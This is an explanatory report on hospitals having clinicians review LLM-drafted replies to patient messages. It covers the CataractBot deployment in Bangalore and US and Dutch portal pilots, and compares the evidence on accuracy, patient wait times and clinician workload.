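# Clinician review of AI answers to patients: accuracy, delay and workload

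## What clinician review is and what it changes

In clinician review, a large language model (LLM) drafts an answer to a patient's question and a trained reviewer checks it. An LLM is an AI system that writes text in reply to text. The reviewer may be a doctor, a nurse or, for questions about appointments and insurance, a hospital coordinator. Many hospitals do this inside the patient portal, the part of an electronic health record where patients write to their care team. Other services work over messaging apps or helplines, and in some newer systems the AI interviews the patient before a physician approves the advice. The services differ mainly in when the patient sees the draft and how many drafts a person reads.

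### From message to reply

A patient who has just had cataract surgery asks the hospital over WhatsApp when she can wash her hair, since water might get into the healing eye. Software finds the passages on bathing in the hospital's own guidance and passes them, with her question, to an LLM, which drafts an answer of a sentence or two. A doctor receives the question and the draft on her phone and either approves the draft or types a correction before the answer goes to the patient.

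At Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, which ran a chatbot of this kind called CataractBot, doctors disagreed about the answer to the question. The chatbot's draft allowed a "head bath", the local term for washing the hair, ten days after surgery, and a doctor approved it. Another doctor changed the answer to "Ideally wait for 2 weeks." *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correction was added to the hospital's store of approved answers, but later patients were still told ten days, two weeks or "10-14 days", and individual doctors kept correcting whichever version they disliked. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) later showed LLM drafts to nine ophthalmologists from the same hospital group. The draft answer to this question gave one week. The doctor who read it would have said two, but he left it unchanged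 because it was "not completely wrong".

An LLM is trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, and it learns a great deal of medicine in the process. But nothing in that training checks a particular sentence against the facts, and the model has no access to a hospital's rules or the details of a patient's operation unless someone supplies them. Fabricated content in a model's output is called hallucination.

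The usual remedy is to instruct the LLM to answer from a knowledge base, a set of approved documents and past answers. For cataract surgery, these might be the consent form, the guidelines for before and after the operation, and a list of common questions. In the lookup step, called retrieval, software converts the question and every passage in the knowledge base into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) fetched the three closest passages and instructed the model to say that it did not know if they held no answer. Retrieval makes the LLM less likely to invent answers, but it doesn't help when the knowledge base holds two answers to the same question or when the doctors who wrote it disagree.

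### Accuracy, delay and workload

Accuracy here means that an answer is correct and complete, and that following it does the patient no harm. Sharma and colleagues had doctors score accuracy, completeness and harm separately. One answer to a question about complete rest after surgery was "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." Doctors scored it low for accuracy and high for harm. Another patient asked whether to take blood pressure medicine on the day of the operation. The answer, which also did badly, was to follow the doctor's instructions carefully, which is true but doesn't tell the patient whether to take the medicine.

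Chatbot answers can score well for accuracy on average and still omit safety advice. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a September 2026 study of chatbot answers about shingles, found a median accuracy score of 4.00 for every chatbot but classed 66 of the 230 answers (29%) as potentially unsafe. Many of these did not tell patients clearly enough to seek care when the disease reaches the eye, the ear or the nervous system. Others left out precautions about medicines. The researchers judged these risks from the answers alone and did not observe injuries.

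A running service can easily measure its approval rate, the share of drafts that reviewers mark as acceptable, but this is a poor measure of accuracy. One doctor approved the ten-day draft, which raised CataractBot's approval rate, but another would have rejected it. A doctor also let the one-week draft through while disagreeing with it. Nobody can count errors about hair washing until the hospital decides how long patients should wait.

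Delay can be measured from when the patient sends her question to either the first answer of any kind or the first answer that a reviewer has verified. For CataractBot, Sachdeva and colleagues measured averages of about nine seconds to the first answer and about 160 minutes to a verified one, and a hospital could truthfully advertise either figure. How much the wait matters depends on the question. A question about hair can wait until the evening, but a patient's relative told Ramjee and colleagues that when eye drops are due every two hours, a reply that takes longer than that comes too late to serve its purpose.

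Workload means the reviewer's minutes and mental effort, including time spent on drafts that are never sent. Computer logs record the minutes. Researchers measure effort with questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate how demanding a task felt. One can change without the other. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot among 162 clinicians in which scores for task load and exhaustion fell but reading and writing times did not change.

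### Why services draft with an LLM, and why they check the drafts

The pressure comes from the growing number of messages patients send. In June 2026, a team led by Jane Long at NYU Langone Health published an analysis in *JAMA* of about 8 billion contacts between patients and care teams from 2020 to 2025, all in the records of Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. Messages written by patients rose by 153%, from 0.99 to 2.50 a year per active patient, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). At those rates, a practice with 2,000 active patients would go from about 38 messages a week to about 96. (The higher figures from the same analysis, 2.2 and 5.4 a year, count only patients who sent messages.) Telephone calls fell by only 6%, and office visits rose by 17%.

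Part of the rise in patient messages came with the pandemic. Primary care physicians each received about 10 requests for medical advice a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020, according to the American Medical Association's *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*. A study of more than 1,700 physicians, cited in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), linked such requests to more work after hours.

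An LLM drafts a reply in seconds, and a clinician should be able to approve a draft faster than write a reply, but Guo and colleagues found that live pilots did not consistently save time. If review limits the time saved, why not send the drafts straight to patients?

In an early study in Boston in 2023, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024, *The effect of using a large language model*) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. An oncologist edited the cases until they were realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send and filled in a survey on each draft. Each physician took 26 cases, for a total of 156 ratings, with two raters for 56 cases and one for the other 44.

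Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reports that the physicians found the draft acceptable without editing in 58.3% of cases and safe in 82.1%. In 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%), they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one (0.6%), a risk of death. In most of the dangerous drafts, GPT-4's medical information was adequate but it got the urgency wrong, failing to tell the patient to come in immediately.

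The gap between 82% and 58% matters as much as the 7%. Roughly a quarter of the ratings were for drafts that a physician thought safe but still would not have sent, so a good part of a reviewer's editing has little to do with preventing injury. The 7% is also imprecise. With 156 ratings, a standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 12%, and it should be a little wider because some drafts had two raters. The cases were invented and all about cancer, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for routine questions, such as those about washing one's hair.

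Chen and colleagues also found that physicians writing alone hardly agreed on what a reply should contain, with a kappa of 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. When they edited GPT-4's drafts, kappa rose to 0.52. The physicians may have become more consistent, or they may have been adopting the model's answers in place of their own judgement, in which case they could also adopt its mistakes.

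GPT-4 is long out of date, and clinicians find drafts from newer models acceptable more often. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 real messages sent to a radiation oncology department, without knowing which system had written each draft. They judged that about 70% of the drafts from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no editing, against about 28% of those from Epic's built-in tool. The models alone do not explain that gap, because the hospital's own set-up for GPT-4.1 and Gemini also retrieved patient records differently and put fewer constraints on the reply. The 70% is also not directly comparable with the 58% for GPT-4, since the cases, raters and rating scales all differ.

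Cao and colleagues did not count errors, but they found some. All three systems recommended a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test every six months for a man whose situation called for something else. One Gemini draft advised fasting before a PSA test, and another included medication information that was not in the patient's chart. Such mistakes appear in replies that are otherwise clear, complete and personal, and a reviewer who does not open the chart is unlikely to notice them.

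Estimates of how often LLM answers are unsafe vary widely. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions were unsafe, and a benchmark called NOHARM that found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases across 24 systems. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, reports occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors in the studies it covers. The estimates probably differ partly because the teams counted different things. The shingles researchers counted a missing warning as unsafe, but a study that checks only for false statements would not. To know its own rate, a service has to measure it on its own patients' questions, using a written definition of harm.

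### Four ways to arrange the check

Suppose the hospital has decided that patients should wait two weeks before washing their hair, but the LLM's draft still allows it after ten days. What the patient reads, and when, depends on the stage at which a clinician reviews the draft.

When clinicians review AI answers before release, the patient sees nothing until a reviewer has approved or corrected the draft, so she has to wait for the review. If the reviewer notices that the ten-day interval is wrong, the patient never sees it. If not, it reaches her with a doctor's approval, and she has less reason to question it than if it had come from a machine. Reviewers also have to read every draft, including the ones they discard to write their own reply.

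"Answer first, verify later" means the patient gets the draft at once, marked as unverified, and a confirmation or correction afterwards. She reads the draft's "ten days" within seconds and the corrected "two weeks" by the afternoon. The error about hair washing does no harm, because the correction arrives well before the tenth day. An error could harm her if she had asked whether to take her blood thinner that morning, because she might act on it before the correction arrived. Reviewers have as many drafts to read as before, though they can fit the reading around surgery and clinics. The service also has the new task of making sure the patient notices the correction.

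In an AI interview followed by physician sign-off, the AI asks the patient about her symptoms and history before it proposes advice, which a physician then approves or changes. In the example about hair, the interview might reveal that the patient's eye has been red and painful since the morning, which would make a question about bathing urgent. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to portal messages and found the models particularly poor at asking patients for more information. With an interview, the patient spends some minutes answering questions before she gets any advice. The physician has more to read for each case and, without a further conversation, learns only what the interview covered.

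Selective review sends only some answers to a reviewer, based on risk, topic or the model's inability to answer. Hair washing is routine and has an answer in the knowledge base, so the patient would get her reply in seconds without taking any of a doctor's time. Reviewers could concentrate on the painful eye. But if the answer in the knowledge base is wrong, every patient who asks would be told ten days, and no reviewer would read those replies.

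## Holding every draft until a clinician approves it

In working hospitals, researchers have mostly studied review before release. In all seven live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 wrote drafts inside Epic's record system and a clinician decided what the patient would read.

### From the patient's message to the sent reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up, which Stanford's hospital used in the summer of 2023. When a patient's message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the written instructions given to an LLM for a task. The record system added the patient's message to the prompt, along with the note from the last clinic visit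 and a few facts from the chart, such as age and allergies. GPT-4 then wrote the draft.

Stanford's system did not draft replies to messages that were not in English, had attachments or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Because of these rules and some technical failures, a quarter of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered had no draft.

The draft is usually ready before anyone opens the message. At UC San Diego, another early adopter, drafts took 55 seconds on average on one day in January 2024, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). If a draft took longer than four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

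The physician sees the patient's message and the draft together, with one button to start from the draft and another to start a blank reply. If she starts from the draft, she can edit it before sending. At UC San Diego, the reply ended by default with a line telling the patient that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it.

One patient there wrote that their knee had stopped hurting but their elbow still hurt. The 103-word draft suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee. In the rest of her 59-word reply, she wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that she would rather examine it first. In the logs, a reply like this counts as one that used the draft.

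The usefulness of a draft depends partly on what the prompt includes. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at the University of Colorado's health system in which some drafts became useful once the prompt included the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note. One patient wrote only that her hot flashes had subsided, and the draft encouraged her to keep to the plant-based diet recorded in that note. But the prompt did not include the type of clinic. When another patient reported yellowish nasal discharge, the draft raised the possibility of a spinal fluid leak, which the researchers thought might be relevant in a neurosurgery clinic but not in the clinic the patient had contacted.

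Regulation can also shape the prompt. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the University Medical Center in Groningen, the Netherlands, instructed the model to give no medical advice. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, acknowledge that this may have made the drafts less useful, since patients' questions are very often medical.

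Services outside hospitals use the same arrangement. At LactApp, a breastfeeding advice service, experts answer the questions and can use or ignore a draft written by an LLM. If a service has no access to medical records, its drafts can draw only on what the mother has said, so the expert has to notice when information is missing.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

In the early American pilots, clinicians left most drafts unused. English and colleagues counted 21,323 drafts in nine clinics between September 2023 and March 2024, of which staff used 2,596, or 12%. Garcia and colleagues report 20% for Stanford, but they averaged each clinician's own rate, which gives clinicians equal weight however many replies they sent. Stanford's clinicians had drafts for an average of 59.4 replies each and used an average of 8.6, or about 14%.

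*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) reported similar results over a longer period at a New York health system. From October 2023 to August 2024, 75 health professionals started from the draft 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the prompts.

The system also wrote drafts for messages that nobody answered, and these drafts made up 80% of the total. Some messages, such as a thank-you, need no written reply, but a draft still appears beside them and someone may read it. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, as seems likely, only about 4% of all drafts became the start of a message to a patient.

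Groningen looks like the exception if draft use is counted by button presses, but less so if it is judged by the wording of the replies. There, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and pressed the button to start from the draft in 529 of them (58%). Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message the clinician finally sent, and in 302 of those 529 replies the word-by-word match was under 10%. The researchers suspect that some clinicians had pressed the wrong button. The draft contributed much of the wording in the other 227 replies, a quarter of the total.

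Use in Groningen also varied by specialty. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, though every specialty had the same prompts. Clinicians in the study were not asked why. Perhaps some specialties receive more questions with a standard answer.

Staff opinions of the drafts also varied by job. English and colleagues surveyed 69 staff in Colorado, and 11 of the 12 nurses agreed they could reply more quickly with drafts, compared with 7 of 14 medical assistants and 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Nurses were also the only group inclined to recommend the tool. On a scale from −100 to 100, their net score was 58, compared with −29 for medical assistants and −43 for physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Only 5 of those 43 clinicians said drafts rarely needed significant edits.

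Nurses differ in how they rate the drafts. At Stanford, the ten gastroenterology nurses who answered the survey gave the tool a net score of 50, but the five primary care nurses gave it −60. These groups are very small. English and colleagues suggest that ratings differ because the groups receive different messages, since physicians tend to get the complicated ones, which are harder for the LLM. This would also fit a pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, in which use rose from 17.5% with 27 physicians to 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. A hospital choosing where to start should therefore consider the messages in each inbox before staff job titles.

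The style of drafts also affects whether staff use them. In New York, physicians preferred short, neutral drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. At Stanford, 8 of the 11 survey comments about draft length were negative. The one clinician who commented favourably called the drafts very thorough and described getting almost a whole letter for a refill request that they would usually have answered in a short sentence.

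### What the logs show about time

Electronic health records log the time of each click, so researchers can measure how long a clinician spends on a message without observing her. They usually measure reading time from when she last opened the message to when she started a reply, and writing time from then until she sent it. Anything else she does during those periods, such as checking the chart or answering the phone, also counts as reading or writing time.

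Of the 23 studies in Hu and colleagues' review, only the one by Tai-Seale and colleagues counts as randomised. In the summer of 2023, 52 primary care physicians volunteered. The researchers chose 25 at random to get drafts immediately, and the other 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians from the same departments, who had not volunteered and had no drafts, served as a comparison. Together, the 122 physicians sent 10,679 replies.

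With drafts available, reading took 21.8% longer (95% interval, 5.2% to 41.0%) and replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so it may not have changed at all. The extra reading took little time in absolute terms. In the group that got drafts first, median reading time went from 26 seconds to 31, an increase of five seconds per message, or two and a half minutes a day for a physician who answers 30 messages.

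This result is uncertain, partly because the researchers planned the study to detect a 20% saving and could easily have missed a saving of 10%. They also compared physicians with and without access to drafts, regardless of whether anyone used them. If most drafts went unused, as they did elsewhere, any benefit from the useful ones would be hard to detect in the average. In the group that had to wait for drafts, median reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds before any arrived. The analysis adjusted for trends that affected everyone, but reading time among the non-volunteers hardly changed, so the drafts may not account for all of the increase.

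Stanford's pilot had more clinicians but a weaker design, with no control group. Garcia and colleagues compared 162 clinicians' reply times during five weeks with drafts to their times in the five weeks before. Average time per reply rose by 11.8 seconds from about 260, a change well within chance. Results varied widely among clinicians. Gastroenterology nurses spent about 50 seconds less on reading and 40 seconds more on writing, while primary care pharmacists spent about 50 seconds more on reading.

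Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues separated replies that used a draft from those that did not, which neither of the other two studies did. Their figures for Groningen show how the time was spent.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading, seconds | Writing, seconds | Total, seconds | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| Started from the draft, match under 10% | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
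| Started from the draft, match 10% or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

The times and word counts are medians, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total. Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started with a blank reply, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin. The four-second difference between their total times could easily be chance. Clinicians who started from a draft and discarded nearly all of it took the longest, but total times did not differ reliably between groups.

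These clinicians chose which drafts to use, and presumably picked the ones that suited the message. If a hospital pressed its staff to use more drafts, they might therefore take longer than 153 seconds. Replies that used a draft were also 20 words longer than those written from scratch, so the clinicians produced more text in the same time. Patients in the study were not asked whether they wanted the longer replies.

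The New York figures are a little more favourable. Staff took a median of 331 seconds when they started from a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%. But Mandal and colleagues, quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, also estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. Staff save time only on replies that they start from a draft, but they may spend extra time reading any draft, including the many for messages that get no reply.

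Predictions made outside live use have been much more optimistic. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024), clinical staff estimated that an LLM adapted for radiation oncology could save nurses 5.2 minutes a message and clinicians 2.4. Stanford's nurses averaged about eight minutes a reply before the pilot, so a saving of that size was possible, but their average changed by less than half a minute. The estimate was for a different tool in a different specialty, and it may still prove right there. A hospital should confirm an estimate like this in its own logs before using it in a business case.

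### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Nearly all these timings come from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Whether switching to a newer model would alone produce the time savings depends partly on how closely a draft can match what a particular clinician wants to say.

Seegmiller and colleagues studied this at Dartmouth, using primary care messages from 2020 to 2024. They started with 610,000 portal messages and paired patients' messages with clinicians' written replies, which gave them 146,000 conversations from 10,105 patients. They used about 144,000 of these to train models and 700 examples for the tests, so the evaluation is fairly ordinary in size despite the large training set.

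In 300 of the 700, the clinician's reply was the one actually sent to the patient. For another 300, four experienced nurses wrote the replies they would send if they had unlimited time. The last 100 used partly invented messages so that the team could publish them and test outside companies' models without exposing patients' data.

The researchers estimated how much editing each draft would need by comparing it with the clinician's own reply, since no clinician edited a draft in this study. For each sentence in the clinician's reply, a second LLM searched the draft for a corresponding passage that she would not have to rewrite. If it found one, the sentence counted as a match (M); otherwise, it counted as something she would have to add (A). Anything left over in the draft counted as something she would have to delete (D). On a set of test examples, the LLM's decisions agreed with the researchers'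 own 96% of the time.

The score for a draft is 2M / (2M + A + D), where M is the number of sentences that match what the clinician would write, A is the number she would have to add, and D is the number she would have to delete. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If she would write five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match hers, she has three to add and eight to delete, so the score is 4/15, or about 0.27.

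That is close to the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 when its prompt described what a good reply contains, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 0.09 or less. Three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B) averaged between 0.10 and 0.16 without special training.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in a clinician's edits, compared with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. In the example, that would take ten deletions and five additions, while using the draft takes 11 edits. But if the clinician had pressed the button for a blank reply, she would only have had to write five sentences. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, so the draft might still help her, but the score doesn't measure that.

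To see whether a colleague would do any better, the researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each one's reply as a draft for the others. The average score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad draft. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that a draft acceptable to one will need a good deal of work from another, which fits the weak agreement among the oncologists in the Boston study.

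Unadapted models tended to explain and advise when a clinician would have asked a question. About 36% of clinicians' replies contained a question about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from the small models. Those drafts offered a medical assessment in 89% of cases, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The draft told her that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

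To change this habit, the team developed a training method called TADPOLE. They first trained the small models on the 144,000 real conversations. They then had a larger model make altered versions of 8,000 replies, improving some by adding an element such as a follow-up question and making others worse by removing it. Finally, they trained the small models on pairs of replies, rewarding them for preferring the improved version to the worse one.

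After this, 29% of drafts contained questions about symptoms, and far fewer contained an assessment. On the partly invented messages, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The best single model reached 0.25, about the same as Gemini. This matters to a hospital that wants to keep patients' messages on its own machines. The paper reports a 33% overall improvement from this kind of adaptation, but that is a relative gain on low scores.

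Most of the gain came from clinicians having less to delete. On the partly invented messages, the share of the draft they could keep rose from 12% to 21%, but the share of their own reply already in the draft fell from 31% to 20%, so they would have less to read but more to write. On replies that clinicians had actually sent, TADPOLE scored 0.14, slightly below the 0.15 from ordinary training on past conversations. Dartmouth announced that the method was used on all six models, but the paper reports using it only on the three small ones.

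The researchers have yet to time anyone using these drafts. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth he would guess that physicians need to edit less than 30% of a draft to see a substantial benefit. But even light editing may not save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content, yet they reported no significant time savings. They were still responsible for the reports, so they had to check all of the text. The study was small and covered clinical reports rather than messages, but the same problem applies to patient portals. Even if a better model left clinicians almost nothing to edit, they would still have to read every draft.

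### Why the work can feel lighter when it takes as long

At Stanford, 73 clinicians filled in surveys before and after the pilot. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. The pilot's logs showed no time saved.

These results can both be true because, as Garcia and colleagues suggest, editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. A clinician who starts with a blank reply has to decide how to begin, put a medical judgement into plain language and find a kind way to say it. One Stanford clinician wrote that the drafts had helped translate medical understanding into language for patients, a task the clinician had never noticed doing. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues cover, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed that drafts could reduce their mental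 load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

Clinicians may also benefit in ways that the logs do not measure. In both San Diego and Groningen, replies became longer but took no more time to produce. A physician who sends a fuller and kinder message in the usual two or three minutes could reasonably feel that the tool had helped. One physician in San Diego said that the empathic tone "makes me feel better sending it".

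But Stanford's survey is weak evidence that the drafts caused so large a fall. Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians used an average of 1.1 drafts each during the five weeks. Among the 21 of them who answered both surveys, task load fell from 65 to 48, more than the average for all respondents. It is hard to see how using one draft could do that. Perhaps the people who answered used more drafts than the others, or perhaps they found it useful to read drafts they didn't use. Scores may also have fallen for some reason unconnected with drafting, such as the novelty of the pilot or the attention that came with it, both of which Garcia and colleagues mention as possible sources of bias. The survey had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

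To find out whether drafts relieve its staff, a hospital should give the same survey at the same time to clinicians who have them and clinicians who don't yet. A staggered start like San Diego's would make this easy. The hospital shouldn't treat relief as a sign of good review, because reviewing feels easier both when the drafts are good and when the reviewer has stopped checking them closely. Telling the two apart takes something like a simulation with planted errors.

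### How soon patients get their reply

These pilots provide very little evidence about delay. In San Diego, Stanford and Groningen, timing started when a clinician opened the message, so it excluded the hours the message had spent in the inbox. Mandal and colleagues report that drafts shortened "turnaround time" in New York by 6.76%, but this figure almost certainly describes how long staff spent on a message once they had started, not how long the patient waited. The medians behind it are the 331 and 355 seconds above, and few patients get a reply from their care team within six minutes.

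For comparison, *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* measured how long 158 patient messages waited for a reply from the care team, without any AI. The average was 22.4 hours and the median was 11.7. If handling a message takes about six minutes, as in New York, it accounts for less than 1% of a wait that long. Patients would not notice a saving of 24 seconds. They would not notice a faster LLM either, because the draft is normally ready within a minute and then waits in the same queue as the message.

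Drafts could still shorten the wait if they reduced the number of people who handle each message. In the prostate cancer clinic, a message typically went to a nurse first, then to a nurse practitioner or similar clinician, and finally to a physician. Each step can add another queue. In Colorado, 9 of the 12 nurses said that drafts let them deal with more messages without forwarding them, and TechTarget reports that support staff in New York also took on more messages. If that holds up, patients might wait hours less even though nobody types faster. But people with less medical training would be approving more of the answers, so a hospital would need to check accuracy as well as speed.

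Sorting patients' messages may reduce delays more than drafting replies does. Guo and colleagues describe a live deployment in which a language model trained to classify messages sent each one to the right staff automatically. Response times fell, and fewer staff had to handle each message.

A hospital can measure the wait from when the message arrived to when the reply went out, and its record system should already hold both times. The hospital should report the slowest tenth of replies as well as the median. In the prostate cancer clinic, the average wait was nearly twice the median, so some patients waited far longer than half a day.

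## Answering at once and checking afterwards

Patients who write to a hospital portal may wait half a day for a reply even when the draft is ready within a minute. With CataractBot, Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore decided to send the draft immediately. Before building it, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed four of the hospital's ophthalmologists and two of its patient coordinators. The coordinators described patients phoning repeatedly, often with medical questions that the coordinators had to take to a doctor. Staff expected patients who had to wait for an answer to keep phoning or search online.

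Cataract surgery is a fairly easy test for this arrangement because it follows well-defined protocols and patients tend to ask the same questions. Ramjee and colleagues chose it partly for these reasons.

### From the question to the green tick

A coordinator signs up the patient and usually a relative, whom the hospital calls an attendant. The patient and relative can type a question, send a voice message or tap one of three suggested questions, in English or any of four Indian languages. Doctors use the bot only in English, so software translates in both directions.

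GPT-4 sorts each message as medical, logistical or small talk and drafts the reply in the same step. For example, a question about drinking tea before the operation is medical, and one about the time of the operation is logistical. Small talk, such as a thank-you, gets a polite reply that nobody checks. For medical and logistical questions, GPT-4 drafts an answer from the knowledge base or, if it finds none there, an "I don't know" reply that suggests booking a consultation. The reply carries a question-mark icon to show that nobody has verified it yet.

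Medical questions go to the surgeon who will operate on the patient, and logistical ones go to a coordinator. On WhatsApp, the surgeon sees the question, the draft, a few facts about the patient and the documents the draft relied on. The question "Is the answer accurate and complete?" appears below them with three buttons.

If the surgeon taps "Yes", the question mark turns into a green tick and the patient gets a message that the answer is verified. If she taps "No", the patient sees a red cross and a request to wait for a correction, which the surgeon then types. The third button sends the question to a coordinator.

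The correction can be very rough. Ho and Jain, in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, describe a surgeon typing little more than a "2" and a "w", which the LLM turns into a polite sentence about waiting two weeks. GPT-4 merges the correction with the original draft, and the patient receives the result with a green tick. The bot never shows the surgeon the merged text, to save her a second check, so the patient may be the first person to read it. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 randomly chosen merged answers and found that GPT-4 had included the correction properly in all of them. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

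The designers meant the third button for forwarding questions that GPT-4 had sorted wrongly, but doctors used it to pass simple medical questions to coordinators, such as what light meal to eat before surgery. Reviewers forwarded about 6% of questions, mostly from doctors to coordinators. Sachdeva and colleagues looked at 60 of the forwarded questions and found that GPT-4 had sorted every one correctly. A hospital that copies this button should decide which medical answers its coordinators may approve.

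If the surgeon has not responded within three hours, the question also goes to a second, senior doctor, and either can deal with it. After six hours, both get a reminder. At 8 am, noon and 4 pm, they get a list of every question that has waited more than six hours. Coordinators have the same system.

Corrections can also change what later patients are told. A senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of corrected answers by email at 8 pm each day. She decides which ones go into the knowledge base and can rewrite them first. She leaves out answers that apply to only one patient, such as when to arrive for surgery. Software adds the accepted answers at 3 am, and GPT-4 is instructed to prefer them to the hospital's original documents.

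Microsoft Research, which built CataractBot with the hospital, has released the software for others to use as *BYOeB* ("Build Your Own expert Bot"). It includes the escalation, the reminders and the emailed spreadsheet, so another hospital would mainly have to supply documents and reviewers. Microsoft's *HealthBots* page lists related services for cancer patients in Manipal and people with diabetic eye disease at Sankara, as well as ASHABot, which answers community health workers' questions.

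### Why the pilot gave doctors more work

The pilot ran from November 2023 to January 2024 with 19 patients, 30 attendants, four doctors and two coordinators. The patients and attendants sent 343 messages. Doctors approved 69.8% of the answers to medical questions unchanged, and coordinators approved 58.6% of the answers to logistical ones. Verification took 163 minutes on average. It took 191 minutes when the answer needed a correction and 151 when it did not, so people who had received a faulty answer waited longer to hear back.

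Ramjee and colleagues report that CataractBot increased doctors' workload, because they had to verify answers and update the knowledge base. In the hospital portals, by contrast, drafts made little difference to the time clinicians spent. This is probably because a portal draft responds to a message that a clinician has to answer anyway, whereas many of the questions put to CataractBot might never have reached a surgeon otherwise. One attendant said that a doctor "would make faces" when she asked about food, and that the bot did not. Six participants used it to double-check things they already knew. It is good that patients can ask such questions, but each one gives a surgeon another answer to check.

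The extra work was small at this scale. One doctor estimated that she spent 15 to 20 seconds on each question. At 20 seconds each, the pilot's 225 medical questions would take 75 minutes, spread over four doctors and about three months. This excludes the nightly spreadsheet and corrections that take longer to type. Some of the work may have replaced phone calls and visits, since seven participants said the bot had saved them time by replacing these, but the researchers did not count calls. Fewer calls would mostly save time for the coordinators, who take them, and the surgeons would still have the extra checking.

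Four participants also said they trusted the bot's unverified answers less after a doctor had overruled one. In one case, the bot warned that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises the pressure in the eye. The doctor then said that coughing was completely fine, and the attendant complained that the bot had alarmed her for nothing.

### What reviewers approved, corrected and ignored

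The larger deployment lasted 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024, and overlapped with the pilot. Coordinators signed up 550 people, 318 of whom sent a total of 1,992 messages. Excluding small talk, five doctors and two coordinators had 1,797 answers to check.

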